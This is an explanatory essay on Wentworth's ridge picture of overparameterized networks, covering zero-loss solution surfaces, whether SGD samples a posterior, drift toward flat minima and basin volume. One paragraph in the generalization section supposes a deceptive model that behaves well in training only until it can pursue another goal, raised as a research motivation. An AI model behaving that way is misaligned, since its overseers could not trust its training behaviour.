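# John Wentworth's ridge picture of overparameterized neural networks

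## Why the perfect solutions form a surface

The ridge picture is a way of thinking about neural networks that have far more adjustable numbers than their training data can determine. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), described it in 2021 in *How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On his account, many settings of these numbers fit the training data perfectly, so no single one is best. Together they form a continuous surface with an enormous number of dimensions, and training ends up somewhere on it.

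A neural network is a function f(x, θ), where x is an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, and θ is a list of k parameters that determine how inputs turn into outputs. Training starts with random parameters and N training examples, each an input x(n) paired with a desired output y(n). A loss function combines the errors on all the examples into one number. A common choice is the squared loss, the sum of (f(x(n), θ) − y(n))² over the examples, which is zero exactly when the network gets every example right. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random part of the data.

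A network is overparameterized when k is much larger than the number of conditions the data impose. Statistics courses have long warned against this because of overfitting. For example, a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, including the measurement noise, and swing wildly in between. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) describes the textbook expectation that exact fits to noisy data will generalize poorly, and the rule of thumb that measurements should outnumber fitted parameters. Deep networks often break this rule and still predict well on new inputs. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), models can follow a "double descent" curve, doing well with many fewer parameters than conditions or with many more, but tending to do badly when the two numbers are about equal.

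Wentworth wrote for people who had heard of this puzzle, and maybe of some papers on it, but had no intuition for what was going on. He assumed they knew linear algebra and multi-dimensional Taylor expansions. He also warned that he had much more expertise in probability and applied mathematics than in deep learning, and hoped commenters would catch any mistakes.

### The counting argument

Perfect prediction of the training data means that θ satisfies

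y(n) = f(x(n), θ) for every n from 1 to N.

With one output per example, fitting the data exactly means solving N equations in k unknowns. If θ* solves them all and we change it by a small amount dθ, the output on example n changes, to first order, by ∇f(x(n), θ*) · dθ, where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. To keep fitting the data, all N of these changes must be zero. If we stack the N gradients as the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian, this condition becomes J dθ = 0.

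These equations are linear, so the allowed directions dθ form a space of dimension k minus the rank of J. Since J has N rows, its rank is at most N, and at least k − N independent directions leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. Wentworth concludes that the perfect solutions form a surface of dimension at least k − N, running along those directions.

For a network with 1,000,000 parameters and 1,000 training examples, the count gives at least 999,000 free directions. If each example has m outputs instead of one, the data impose mN conditions and the bound drops to k − mN, so with ten outputs the same network has at least 990,000. But ImageNet, a standard collection of roughly a million training pictures in a thousand classes, imposes around a billion conditions if the network has to match a target value for every class, and many well-known image networks have fewer parameters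 than that.

Wentworth illustrates the count with a toy example. He takes 100 data points scattered around a straight line and fits a slope c plus a separate noise term ξ(n) for each point, so that y(n) = c·x(n) + ξ(n). This gives 101 parameters and 100 equations. The solutions form a line, because for any slope, the noise terms can make up the difference between c·x(n) and y(n). In a second version, he splits each noise term into 100 smaller ones, which gives 10,001 parameters and a solution surface of 9,901 dimensions. The first-order count is exact here because the equations are linear. He expects similar reasoning to hold for generative models and reinforcement learning, with different equations.

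Wentworth calls the set of perfect solutions a ridge because he plots an objective for which higher is better. Most papers plot the loss instead, so the same set appears as the floor of a valley, but the two pictures are equivalent. He also argues that training in effect draws a random sample from this surface, which is a separate claim with its own problems.

### Where the proof falls short

The count does not quite prove that one perfect solution implies a whole surface of them, although Wentworth presents it as a proof. The free directions keep the outputs fixed only to first order, so second-order effects may break the perfect fit after a step of any nonzero length.

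Having more parameters than equations does not guarantee a surface of solutions. Suppose a model has two parameters and output f = θ₁² + θ₂², and the target output is y = 0. The only solution is θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, because any step away from it raises the output above zero. Yet with one equation in two unknowns, counting predicts at least one free direction. Both derivatives are also zero at the solution, so to first order *every* direction is free.

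The function f = θ₁θ₂ fails more mildly. It is about the smallest two-layer network possible, with one weight feeding into another and the input fixed at 1. For y = 1, the solutions form a smooth curve, the hyperbola θ₂ = 1/θ₁. For y = 0, they form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Away from the crossing, the solutions still form a one-dimensional surface. At the crossing, every direction in the plane is free by the first-order test, although a step along the diagonal changes the output.

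In both bad cases the gradient is zero at the problematic point, so the Jacobian has rank 0 instead of 1. The standard fix is to require that J have full rank N at the solution θ*. Then, by the implicit function theorem, the solutions near θ* are the points where N of the parameters are smooth functions of the remaining k − N, just as θ₂ = 1/θ₁ on the hyperbola. These solutions form a smooth surface of dimension k − N, and the first-order directions are its tangent directions at θ*.

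*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) tested whether the Jacobian has full rank in two-layer networks, using 100 random initializations for each combination of input dimension, width and data set size. The width at which full rank became likely grew in proportion to the number of examples, and more slowly when the inputs had more dimensions. For networks with a much larger surplus of parameters, *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) finds that the Jacobian almost always has full rank if the matrix of input data does. This is encouraging, but the result is about parameter space as a whole. The solution surface has zero volume in that space, so the Jacobian could still lack full rank there.

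Cooper got around this difficulty in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2018), three years before Wentworth's post. The theorem covers networks of any architecture with more parameters (k) than training examples (N), distinct inputs, one output, and outputs that depend smoothly on the parameters, which in practice means a smooth activation function. It uses squared loss, though absolute error works equally well. Under these assumptions, the set of zero-loss parameters is "generically" a smooth surface of dimension k − N, possibly empty. "Generically" means that the data may first need an arbitrarily small change.

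The proof varies the labels instead of the parameters. The N errors form one map H, which takes θ to the vector of differences f(x(n), θ) − y(n), and the solution set is where H = 0. A smooth map like H may take some values at points where its Jacobian loses rank. By Sard's theorem, a target drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of these values. If zero is one of them, the proof chooses a target r that is not, as close to zero as desired, and adds its entries to the labels. The Jacobian then has full rank at every solution for the shifted labels.

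For the toy functions, shifting the label of θ₁θ₂ from 0 to 0.001 turns the crossing axes into a smooth hyperbola. Shifting the label of θ₁² + θ₂² from 0 to 0.001 turns the single point into a small circle, while shifting it to −0.001 leaves no solution, hence "possibly empty". Noisy measurements can reasonably be treated as generic, but this assumption is less safe for labels with exact values or data that a smaller network could reproduce exactly. The smooth hyperbola at 0.001 also still looks like a crossing at larger scales. Singular learning theory provides a way to measure how such crossings affect the volume of nearby low-loss parameter settings.

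Whether any perfect solution exists is a separate question that depends on the architecture. For ordinary feedforward networks, Cooper constructs one explicitly when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The construction projects every input to a distinct number, places one neuron's threshold below each number in turn, and solves the resulting triangular system for the outgoing weights. It needs an activation function that is zero for negative inputs and then rises smoothly, which excludes the usual sigmoid and tanh. In a follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects solutions to exist at much smaller widths. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) proves that they exist for another class of feedforward networks.

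Cooper also links the surface to a measurable quantity, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Where the squared loss is zero, the Hessian equals 2JᵀJ, so with a full-rank Jacobian it has N positive eigenvalues and k − N that are exactly zero. Earlier experiments on trained networks had found roughly this pattern, with most eigenvalues near zero, though a few were slightly negative.

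### Redundant neurons and paths along the surface

Cooper's theorem gives the surface's dimension but does not establish whether the surface is connected. It also does not cover a second source of free directions, which is unrelated to a shortage of data. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start from a network with only as many neurons as it needs, whose perfect solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons. Adding one neuron to each layer joins all these points into one connected set.

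If the spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output, so they can move until they equal those of a useful neuron. The two neurons then compute the same quantity, and outgoing weight can shift from one to the other without changing the network's output. Once all of it has shifted, the neurons have switched roles, and the network has moved from one ordering of its neurons to another at zero loss throughout. For a two-layer network that needs two hidden neurons and has three, the connected set of perfect solutions consists of 12 flat pieces; for one that needs three and has four, it consists of 60. These pieces cross, so the set is not a smooth surface in Cooper's sense. The set persists even with unlimited training data, when k − N is far below zero, which is a good reason to keep Wentworth's "at least".

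Experiments on trained networks also suggest that the solutions are connected. Şimşek and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which researchers joined separately trained networks by simple curves along which the loss barely rose. In 2022 a team in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, which trains new alignment researchers, tried to use such paths in a short research sprint under Wentworth. The team called the solution surface a Rashomon manifold and its connected parts ridges. They hoped to move along a ridge from a trained network to an equally good one that people could understand. For instance, if they reached a point where all the outgoing weights of some neuron were zero, they could delete that neuron without changing the network's output. Repeating this should leave a much smaller network with the same performance.

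The sprint got as far as finding a low-loss path between two solutions. The team trained two copies of PreResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, and connected them with a curve that avoided the higher loss on the straight line between them. They then estimated the curvature of the loss along the path. They expected it to be zero in the direction of the path, as it should be on a true solution surface. It was smaller than in the other directions they measured, but not zero, and they suspected noise. Another possible explanation is that networks that stop short of zero loss lie near the surface rather than on it, where the curvature along a level path need not be zero.

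The team's mathematics had a gap similar to Wentworth's. Their write-up argued that the best models form a smooth surface because the loss is a "submersion", a map whose derivative never vanishes. Commenters pointed out that a function with a minimum cannot be a submersion, since its gradient is zero there, and one of the authors agreed and took responsibility for the error. The full-rank condition should apply to the map from parameters to training outputs, not to the loss. One commenter gave x²y², the square of the crossing-lines example, as a loss that looks well behaved but whose minima do not form a smooth surface. The same author added that the loss may still increase at fourth order along a direction with zero curvature, and guessed that this is rare. It happens when the model's output is θ₁² + θ₂² and the label is 0, because the squared loss then has a Hessian of zero at the origin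 but increases in every direction.

*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, the write-up of a companion sprint, tested a stronger hypothesis. It argued that all networks on one ridge should share a "skeleton" of important weights, because small steps at constant loss cannot change a network's internal machinery. The researchers trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, pushed many weights toward zero with a penalty, deleted those below a threshold, and compared the networks' answers on handwritten digits that neither had seen. The pruned networks did not converge. The write-up notes that researchers dispute whether one ridge runs through all the optima. A commenter raised the more basic objection that unused neurons can gradually turn into a second, different network, which then replaces the first. Şimşek and colleagues' spare neuron is a small example of this. A path of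 constant loss is therefore weak evidence that the networks at its two ends work alike.

### Which networks have such a surface

So far, we have assumed that the loss can reach zero and includes only prediction error. Common practice departs from these assumptions in several ways.

Weight decay, the mildest, shrinks the parameters a little at every step, roughly as if the loss included a penalty μ(θ₁² + θ₂² + …). For μ between 0 and 1, adding that penalty to the squared loss for θ₁θ₂ with y = 1 reduces the hyperbola of minima to two points, θ₁ = θ₂ = ±√(1 − μ), neither of which fits the data exactly. Some free directions can survive, such as rotations between the layers of a linear network, which leave the penalty unchanged. When the penalty is small, the path of training also still reflects the old surface. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) finds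 that a toy network that multiplies its weights together trains in two phases, first descending to the surface and then moving along it toward a flatter region. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) treats the limit of very small weight decay as a search for the smallest parameters on the zero-loss surface.

The cross-entropy loss, standard for classifiers and language models, has no zero-loss surface. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, so it reaches zero only at probability 1, which the usual output layer can produce only with infinitely large scores. A network that already classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores, so the loss has no minimum at finite parameter values. One can still study the region where the loss stays below some threshold, but that region is not a surface, because it has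 all k dimensions of parameter space.

In large language models, the parameters don't outnumber the conditions. These models train by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each token supplies at least one condition. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the post's premise was already doubtful for language models when Wentworth wrote it. The number of tokens per parameter has since grown. According to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models (2026), the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter, while the smaller has 284 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, about 113 per parameter. Both were also trained with weight decay. The ratio is higher still for smaller models. The software company JetBrains trained Mellum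 2, a general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, on about 10.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter, according to its *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

These choices are common. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 base models against their developers' reports. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was 210 training tokens per parameter for models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and about 6,800 for those with fewer than 1 billion. Even if a developer had gone through the same text four times, a ratio of 1,040 would still mean 260 different tokens for each parameter.

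Having more equations than unknowns rules out a perfect fit only if the equations conflict. The equations for text conflict because the same opening words continue differently in different documents, and no network can give probability 1 to both continuations. Storage is also a limit. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure carried over to DeepSeek's larger model, the model could store less than a fifth of a bit for each token it trained on.

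Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small specialized data set, can again leave more parameters than conditions. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture of about 0.71 billion tokens, most of them records of work in a computer terminal, for a model with 120 billion parameters. Count one condition per token, the probability of the token that actually came next. Parameters then outnumber conditions by roughly 170 to 1 if all the parameters can change. Many developers instead freeze the model and train a small add-on, in which case k is the number of parameters in the add-on. Even when parameters outnumber conditions, a short fine-tuning run may stop long before the network fits every example.

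## How training picks a point on the surface

If every point on the surface fits the training data perfectly, the loss alone can't determine where training ends. In the second half of *How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, Wentworth argues that the endpoint depends mainly on the starting point. Because the starting point is random, the endpoint is too, and he argues that it is roughly a sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of initial parameters (the prior) conditioned on a perfect fit.

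Wentworth starts from the observation that the parameters of large networks change very little during training, so Taylor approximations should work well. Close to the surface, the gradient is perpendicular to it. Gradient descent should therefore stop at the perfect solution closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance. SGD adds some random movement along the surface, which he expects to average out.

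The chance of ending near a solution θ* is then the chance of starting closer to θ* than to any other solution. Wentworth splits this into the volume of such starting points and the average density of the initial distribution within that volume. He then ignores the volume, assuming that the surface curves by about the same amount everywhere, and takes the average density to be proportional to the density at θ*. He calls both approximations "really hand-wavy". This leaves the prior restricted to the surface, which he identifies with Bayes' rule. He had not seen anyone check the approximations directly, but thought that the results of sampling experiments like those in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) could hold robustly only if the approximations did.

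### A case where the argument is exact

Wentworth illustrates this with his toy model y(n) = c·x(n) + ξ(n), on data with a true slope of 1. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 1.010. With one noise term per point, he draws all the starting values from a standard normal distribution and runs gradient descent, which gives 1.046. With 100 small noise terms per point, he gets 1.031. The fitted lines look the same, but he describes 1.010 as an estimate and the other two slopes as approximate samples from a posterior.

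With one noise term per point, the sampling is exact. Call the starting values c₀ and ξ₀(n), and let S be the sum of x(n)². Every gradient is a combination of the rows of the Jacobian, which are perpendicular to the solution line, so descent never moves along that line. It ends at the closest solution, where the slope is

c = (c₀ + Σ x(n)(y(n) − ξ₀(n))) / (1 + S).

Over random starts, c has a normal distribution with mean Σ x(n)y(n) / (1 + S) and variance 1/(1 + S). A Bayesian with a standard normal prior on the slope who assumes standard normal noise gets a posterior with the same mean and variance.

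For example, S = 5 for two data points with x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 3). Descent from c₀ = 0.6 and ξ₀ = (−0.5, 0.2) ends at c = (0.6 + 1.5 + 5.6)/6 ≈ 1.283. The noise terms end at −0.283 and 0.433, which makes both predictions exact. Least squares gives c = 7/5 = 1.4, while the posterior for c has mean 7/6 ≈ 1.167 and standard deviation 0.41.

The match occurs because the random start is drawn from an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. The start's component along the flat solution surface is therefore independent of its component perpendicular to the surface. Descent keeps the first component and changes the second to the value that puts the point on the surface. Conditioning on a perfect fit also fixes the perpendicular component and leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Both of Wentworth's hand-wavy approximations are exact in this case.

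Statisticians already used this trick under the name "sample-then-optimise". *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits it to a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille, and *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives the formula for general Bayesian linear models. The general version weights the distance from the starting point, so that moving a parameter by a given amount adds more to the distance if its prior variance is small.

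Plain gradient descent has no such weights, so Wentworth's version with 100 noise terms per point is only approximate. He draws the slope from a standard normal distribution but each small noise term uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/3. He then multiplies the sum of the noise terms by √(3/100) so that the total noise has variance 1. The statistical model is nearly the same as before, but descent now adjusts the noise too much and the slope too little. The slope's mean becomes Σ x(n)y(n) / (3 + S) and its variance (9 + S)/(3 + S)². At S = 100, the variance is 0.0103 instead of 0.0099, too small a difference to see in a plot. At S = 5, it is 0.219 instead of 0.167. Using standard normal noise terms multiplied by 1/10 would make the match exact. Real networks usually start with different spreads in different layers, so they have the same problem.

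A commenter raised a different objection to the example. Suppose x is the time of day and y is a temperature reading. A model that has memorized the noise in one 8:00 reading will add the same noise to its prediction for 8:00 on another day, because its lookup table still applies to that input. The commenter is right, and even with the correct slope, the memorized term doubles the expected squared error at that time. The extra error is limited to the exact training inputs only because Wentworth made each noise term apply to a single point. A real network has to fit the noise with the same parameters it uses everywhere else, and the example does not show that it will do so harmlessly.

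### Curved surfaces

Another commenter objected that gradient descent is local, can follow highly nonlinear paths, and has no memory of where it started. Memory is unnecessary in linear regression because gradient descent never moves along the surface. The objection is stronger when the surface is curved. *The Geometry of Grokking* proves that gradients become perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the parameters approach it, which supports this step in Wentworth's argument near the surface but not farther away.

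Gradient descent can end at a solution other than the one closest to its starting point. For example, in the model f = θ₁θ₂ with target 1, gradient descent with very small steps keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant. Starting from (1.5, −1), it ends at about (1.34, 0.74), while the solution closest to the start is about (1.92, 0.52). The endpoint is only 11% farther from the start than the closest solution is, but the two solutions are far apart.

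Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved a weaker version of the nearest-point claim for nonlinear models. They assume that the Jacobian does not change much near the start and that its singular values there lie between α and β. With small enough steps, descent then reaches a perfect solution at most β/α times as far from the start as the closest one. This bound limits how far training travels, but the solution it reaches can still be well away from the closest one. On a flat surface, if the closest solution is a distance d from the start, a solution at distance 1.1d can be almost d/2 away from the closest one.

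Curvature also makes it risky to ignore the volume factor. The volume of starting points per unit of surface is a product with one factor for each direction along the surface. In the earlier example, with 999,000 free directions, changing each factor by one part in 100,000 changes the product about 22,000-fold. Wentworth thought it reasonable to ignore the volume factor unless the curvature varied by many orders of magnitude, but much smaller differences could matter in high dimensions.

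The last step also has a gap, which he does not mention. Conditioning on an exact fit is the limit of conditioning on a nearly exact fit, and more parameter settings nearly fit the data where the outputs change little with the parameters. The posterior density on the surface is therefore the prior density divided by √det(JJᵀ), where J is the Jacobian. In linear regression J is constant, so the divisor makes no difference. On the hyperbola θ₁θ₂ = 1, the divisor gives the point (1, 1) about 2.8 times as much weight as (4, 1/4), before accounting for the prior.

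### Very wide networks

Wentworth's claim that parameters barely move is well supported for one kind of network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank like one over the square root of the width, and the change in the layers between them like one over the width. They also proved that, with a small enough learning rate, training a sufficiently wide network closely follows the training of the linear approximation

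f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. Training then depends on the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀), which measures how much a step that changes the output on x′ also changes the output on x. In this "kernel" or "lazy" regime, descent really does go to the nearest solution of the linearized problem.

Even here, the result is generally not a posterior sample. Before training, the outputs of a very wide network are jointly Gaussian over random starts, with covariance K. Exact Bayesian inference gives a mean prediction of K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Y at a new input x, where X and Y are the training inputs and outputs. Full training with squared loss gives the same formula with Θ in place of K, and the two kernels usually differ. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent "does not generate samples from the posterior of any probabilistic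 model", except in special cases such as a linear network without bias terms.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the extra term to the layers before the last. Θ equals K plus contributions from all of those layers, which help to fit the data but don't add matching random variation to the initial outputs. In Wentworth's regression, every parameter that helps to fit the data also adds matching variation to the initial output. The projection argument also fails geometrically, because each random start has its own linear approximation and so its own flat surface, but conditioning requires one surface for all starts.

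We can restore the match by freezing every layer except the last. Training then samples the exact posterior, but the earlier layers learn nothing. He et al. instead add a fixed random function that supplies the missing variation. This lets all layers train, but the samples come from a posterior whose prior has covariance Θ rather than K. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives special training settings under which an ensemble of infinitely wide networks performs exact Bayesian inference. Ordinary training satisfies none of these conditions, so Wentworth's conclusion is at best approximate even where his premise about small movements holds.

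### When features change

Whether a wide network is in the kernel regime also depends on how its weights, outputs and learning rate are scaled. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes how, for a broad family of scalings, a network in the infinite-width limit either stays in the kernel regime or learns features, meaning that training changes how its hidden layers represent inputs. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that dividing the outputs by the square root of the width and keeping the learning rate constant is enough to allow feature learning. Starting from small weights has a similar effect, because the weights then have to grow a lot to fit the data.

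Small changes in individual weights can also add up to large changes in features. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 incoming weights of typical size 0.01, each multiplied by an input of magnitude about 1. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is around 1. If training changes each weight by only 0.0001, but gives each change the same sign as its input, the sum also changes by about 1. An animation of the weights would show almost no movement. Wentworth cites such an animation as evidence that linear or quadratic approximations should work, but it cannot show whether they do.

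In the feature-learning regime, the Jacobian changes during training, so the linear problem behind the nearest-point argument no longer describes the path training takes. This regime matters because the kernel regime fails to explain why neural networks generalize better than kernel methods, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*.

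### Drift along the surface

Wentworth's claim about SGD, that its noise averages out, is true to first order in the learning rate. Over long runs, second-order effects can accumulate. The model f = θ₁θ₂ with target 1 shows how. Take half the squared error as the loss, and at every step add fresh noise of +σ or −σ to the target. If r is the current error, including the noise, and η is the learning rate, one step changes the parameters to

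θ₁ − ηrθ₂ and θ₂ − ηrθ₁.

Squaring and subtracting shows that each step multiplies θ₁² − θ₂² by exactly 1 − η²r². Without noise, r soon goes to zero and the difference hardly changes, so the endpoint depends on the start. Noise keeps r² near σ², so the difference keeps shrinking, halving about every 7,000 steps for η = 0.01 and σ = 1. The parameters drift along the hyperbola toward (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the valley's two flattest points. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a common measure of sharpness, is θ₁² + θ₂² on the hyperbola, and it falls from 4.25 at (2, 0.5) to 2 at (1, 1).

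*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proved a local version of this for networks of any architecture. With label noise, a perfect solution attracts SGD only if no nearby perfect solution has a smaller average squared length of the gradients ∇f(x(n), θ). *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extended the result beyond a small neighborhood, showing that label-noise SGD behaves as if it were minimizing the loss plus a sharpness penalty. This penalty grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

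Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, give an intuitive explanation. The noise quickly shakes the parameters back and forth across the valley, and because the valley's width changes along its floor, the shaking produces a small average push toward wider places. If we measure time t in units of 1/η² steps, then for small η the parameters follow

dθ/dt = −(σ²/4) P ∇ tr H(θ),

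where H is the Hessian, tr H is the sum of its eigenvalues, and P keeps only movement along the surface. For θ₁θ₂ = 1, this gives the same rate of shrinkage as the direct calculation. Other kinds of noise behave differently. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, Li and colleagues find a random walk along the surface, much as Wentworth imagined, combined with a drift toward flatter places.

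The drift can change what a network learns. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise, but error on new measurements fell to zero only with label noise, and much later. Li and colleagues analyze a model whose large-scale initialization puts it in the kernel regime, on a task where the true rule uses only a few of d possible inputs. The number of examples that label-noise SGD needs grows only with the logarithm of d. With N examples, gradient descent on the linearized model has an expected error of at least (1 − N/d) times that of always predicting zero. For 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

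These results rely on noise that persists after the network fits the data. Ordinary mini-batch noise disappears at a perfect fit, because every example's gradient is then zero. Damian and colleagues point out that mini-batch SGD stays at a perfect fit if it starts there, however poorly that solution generalizes. Wentworth's assumption is therefore reasonable for clean labels, an exact fit and small steps. But Blanc and colleagues observe that label noise is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with slightly different answers, and they suggest that data that are hard to fit might produce a similar effect without added noise. Text may be an example, because the same passage can continue in different ways.

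Even without noise, large steps can also make training end somewhere other than the nearest point. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) notes that all perfect solutions are fixed points of SGD, but some are unstable. For full-batch gradient descent, a solution is unstable if the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. *Product-Stability* (2026) studies this for losses that depend on a product of two parameters. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so in the example above, descent that starts very close to (2, 0.5) will move away from it.

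Zhang and colleagues recently also tested the drift in larger networks. They trained WideResNets, a type of image classifier, on 64 pictures. Training closely followed the linearized model without label noise, but with label noise the first layer's weights shrank and the network left the kernel regime. In a larger experiment with the image classifier ResNet-18, randomly changing 5 to 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by around 1.5%.

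But SGD does not always tend toward flatness. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), Xu, Beneventano and colleagues argue that it tends toward solutions where the gradient varies least between batches. They solve this exactly for deep linear networks. Their model ends at the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across all outputs, which was automatically true in earlier studies because their networks had one output. Otherwise, training can move toward sharper solutions. In the simplest case, a very deep network with two outputs, one ten times as noisy as the other, ends up about three times as sharp as the flattest solution. Unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Xu and colleagues suggest that language data would have this effect, since words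 like "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns and verbs.

The direction of drift also depends on the optimizer. Adam, an alternative to SGD, adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), Adam reduces a different measure of sharpness than SGD does, so the two can end at different solutions even when they start from the same point.

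## Whether large regions of good solutions explain generalization

Even if training did draw a random point from the solution surface, the resulting network would predict well on new inputs only if good solutions made up most of that surface. The *volume hypothesis* holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the space than those that generalize badly. To explain why trained networks generalize, we also need a second claim, that training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Wentworth's post argues for the second claim. Most of the experiments below test the first, but many also compare trained networks with randomly sampled ones, which is directly relevant to his argument.

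Alignment researchers care about this because a model can behave well in training for different reasons. It may have learned what its designers intended, or it may be deceptive, behaving well only until it can pursue some other goal. Both models could reach the same loss. If basin volume determines which one training produces, researchers might be able to predict the result by comparing the two volumes. A commenter on LessWrong described this hope in a discussion of basin flatness. The commenter knew of some evidence that SGD prefers flatter basins but did not find it conclusive, and said they did not follow the area closely.

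### The volume of a basin

If the loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum, its Hessian H determines the volume of the basin, as the introductory post *Hessian and Basin volume* explains. Let the basin be the region where the loss is less than T above its minimum. Moving a distance d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by ½hd², so the basin extends √(2T/h) in that direction. It is an ellipsoid with volume

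V = C (2T)^(k/2) / √(det H),

where C is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions and det H is the product of the eigenvalues.

This formula fails on the solution surface because at least k − N eigenvalues are zero there, so the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. Real basins can also have infinite volume. For example, if a pixel is black in every image, the weights that multiply it can take any value without affecting the outputs. The post suggests two fixes. One is to add a weight decay penalty of μ(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), which adds 2μ to every eigenvalue, so none of them is zero. The other is to weight the volume by the distribution of starting parameters, because training never reaches points that are extremely far away. If that distribution is Gaussian, this has approximately the same effect as adding a constant to every eigenvalue.

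After either fix, the size of the basin depends strongly on the number of flat directions. If 2μ = 0.0001, changing one eigenvalue from 1 to 0 makes the basin 100 times larger, and changing five makes it 10 billion times larger. If two perfect solutions have the same number of flat directions, their relative basin sizes depend mainly on the nonzero eigenvalues. For squared loss, the product of these eigenvalues is proportional to det(JJᵀ), the same factor that was missing from Wentworth's derivation of the posterior.

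Label noise reduces the sum of the eigenvalues, a measure of sharpness that does not determine basin volume. The pairs (1, 1) and (1.99, 0.01) have the same sum, but the second gives a basin with about seven times the volume. SGD's drift toward a smaller sum therefore does not necessarily lead to larger basins. *Hessian and Basin volume* criticizes most published measures of flatness for, in effect, tracking the sum.

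### Wentworth's argument about modularity

In October 2021, Wentworth used broad optima to predict the internal structure of trained systems. He argued that natural selection and gradient descent can find a design only if similar designs also work fairly well, so they should produce broad optima. He expected systems at these optima to be modular, made of parts that affect each other through only a few variables. If such a part has many parameters, many changes inside it should leave the rest of the system unaffected.

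But we can also treat a whole network as one big module, and it too can change internally in many ways without changing its output. A commenter pointed out in a later discussion that the argument works only if two modules, each with half the parameters, have more freedom than one module with all of them. The opposite seems at least as plausible, since two modules have to produce the right behavior in two places. Counting equations supports this objection, because fixing what each module passes on for every training example adds conditions to those the data already impose.

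Wentworth also gave a mathematical argument, but it has the sign reversed. For two parameters, let the Hessian have diagonal entries a and b and interaction term c, so that its determinant is ab − c². The determinant is largest when c = 0, and he concluded that the peak is broadest when parameters don't interact. But the basin's volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it is smallest when c = 0. With a = b = 2, raising c from 0 to 1.9 cuts the determinant from 4 to 0.39 and makes the basin about 3.2 times larger. The basin stretches in the direction that raises one parameter and lowers the other, because moving that way barely changes the loss.

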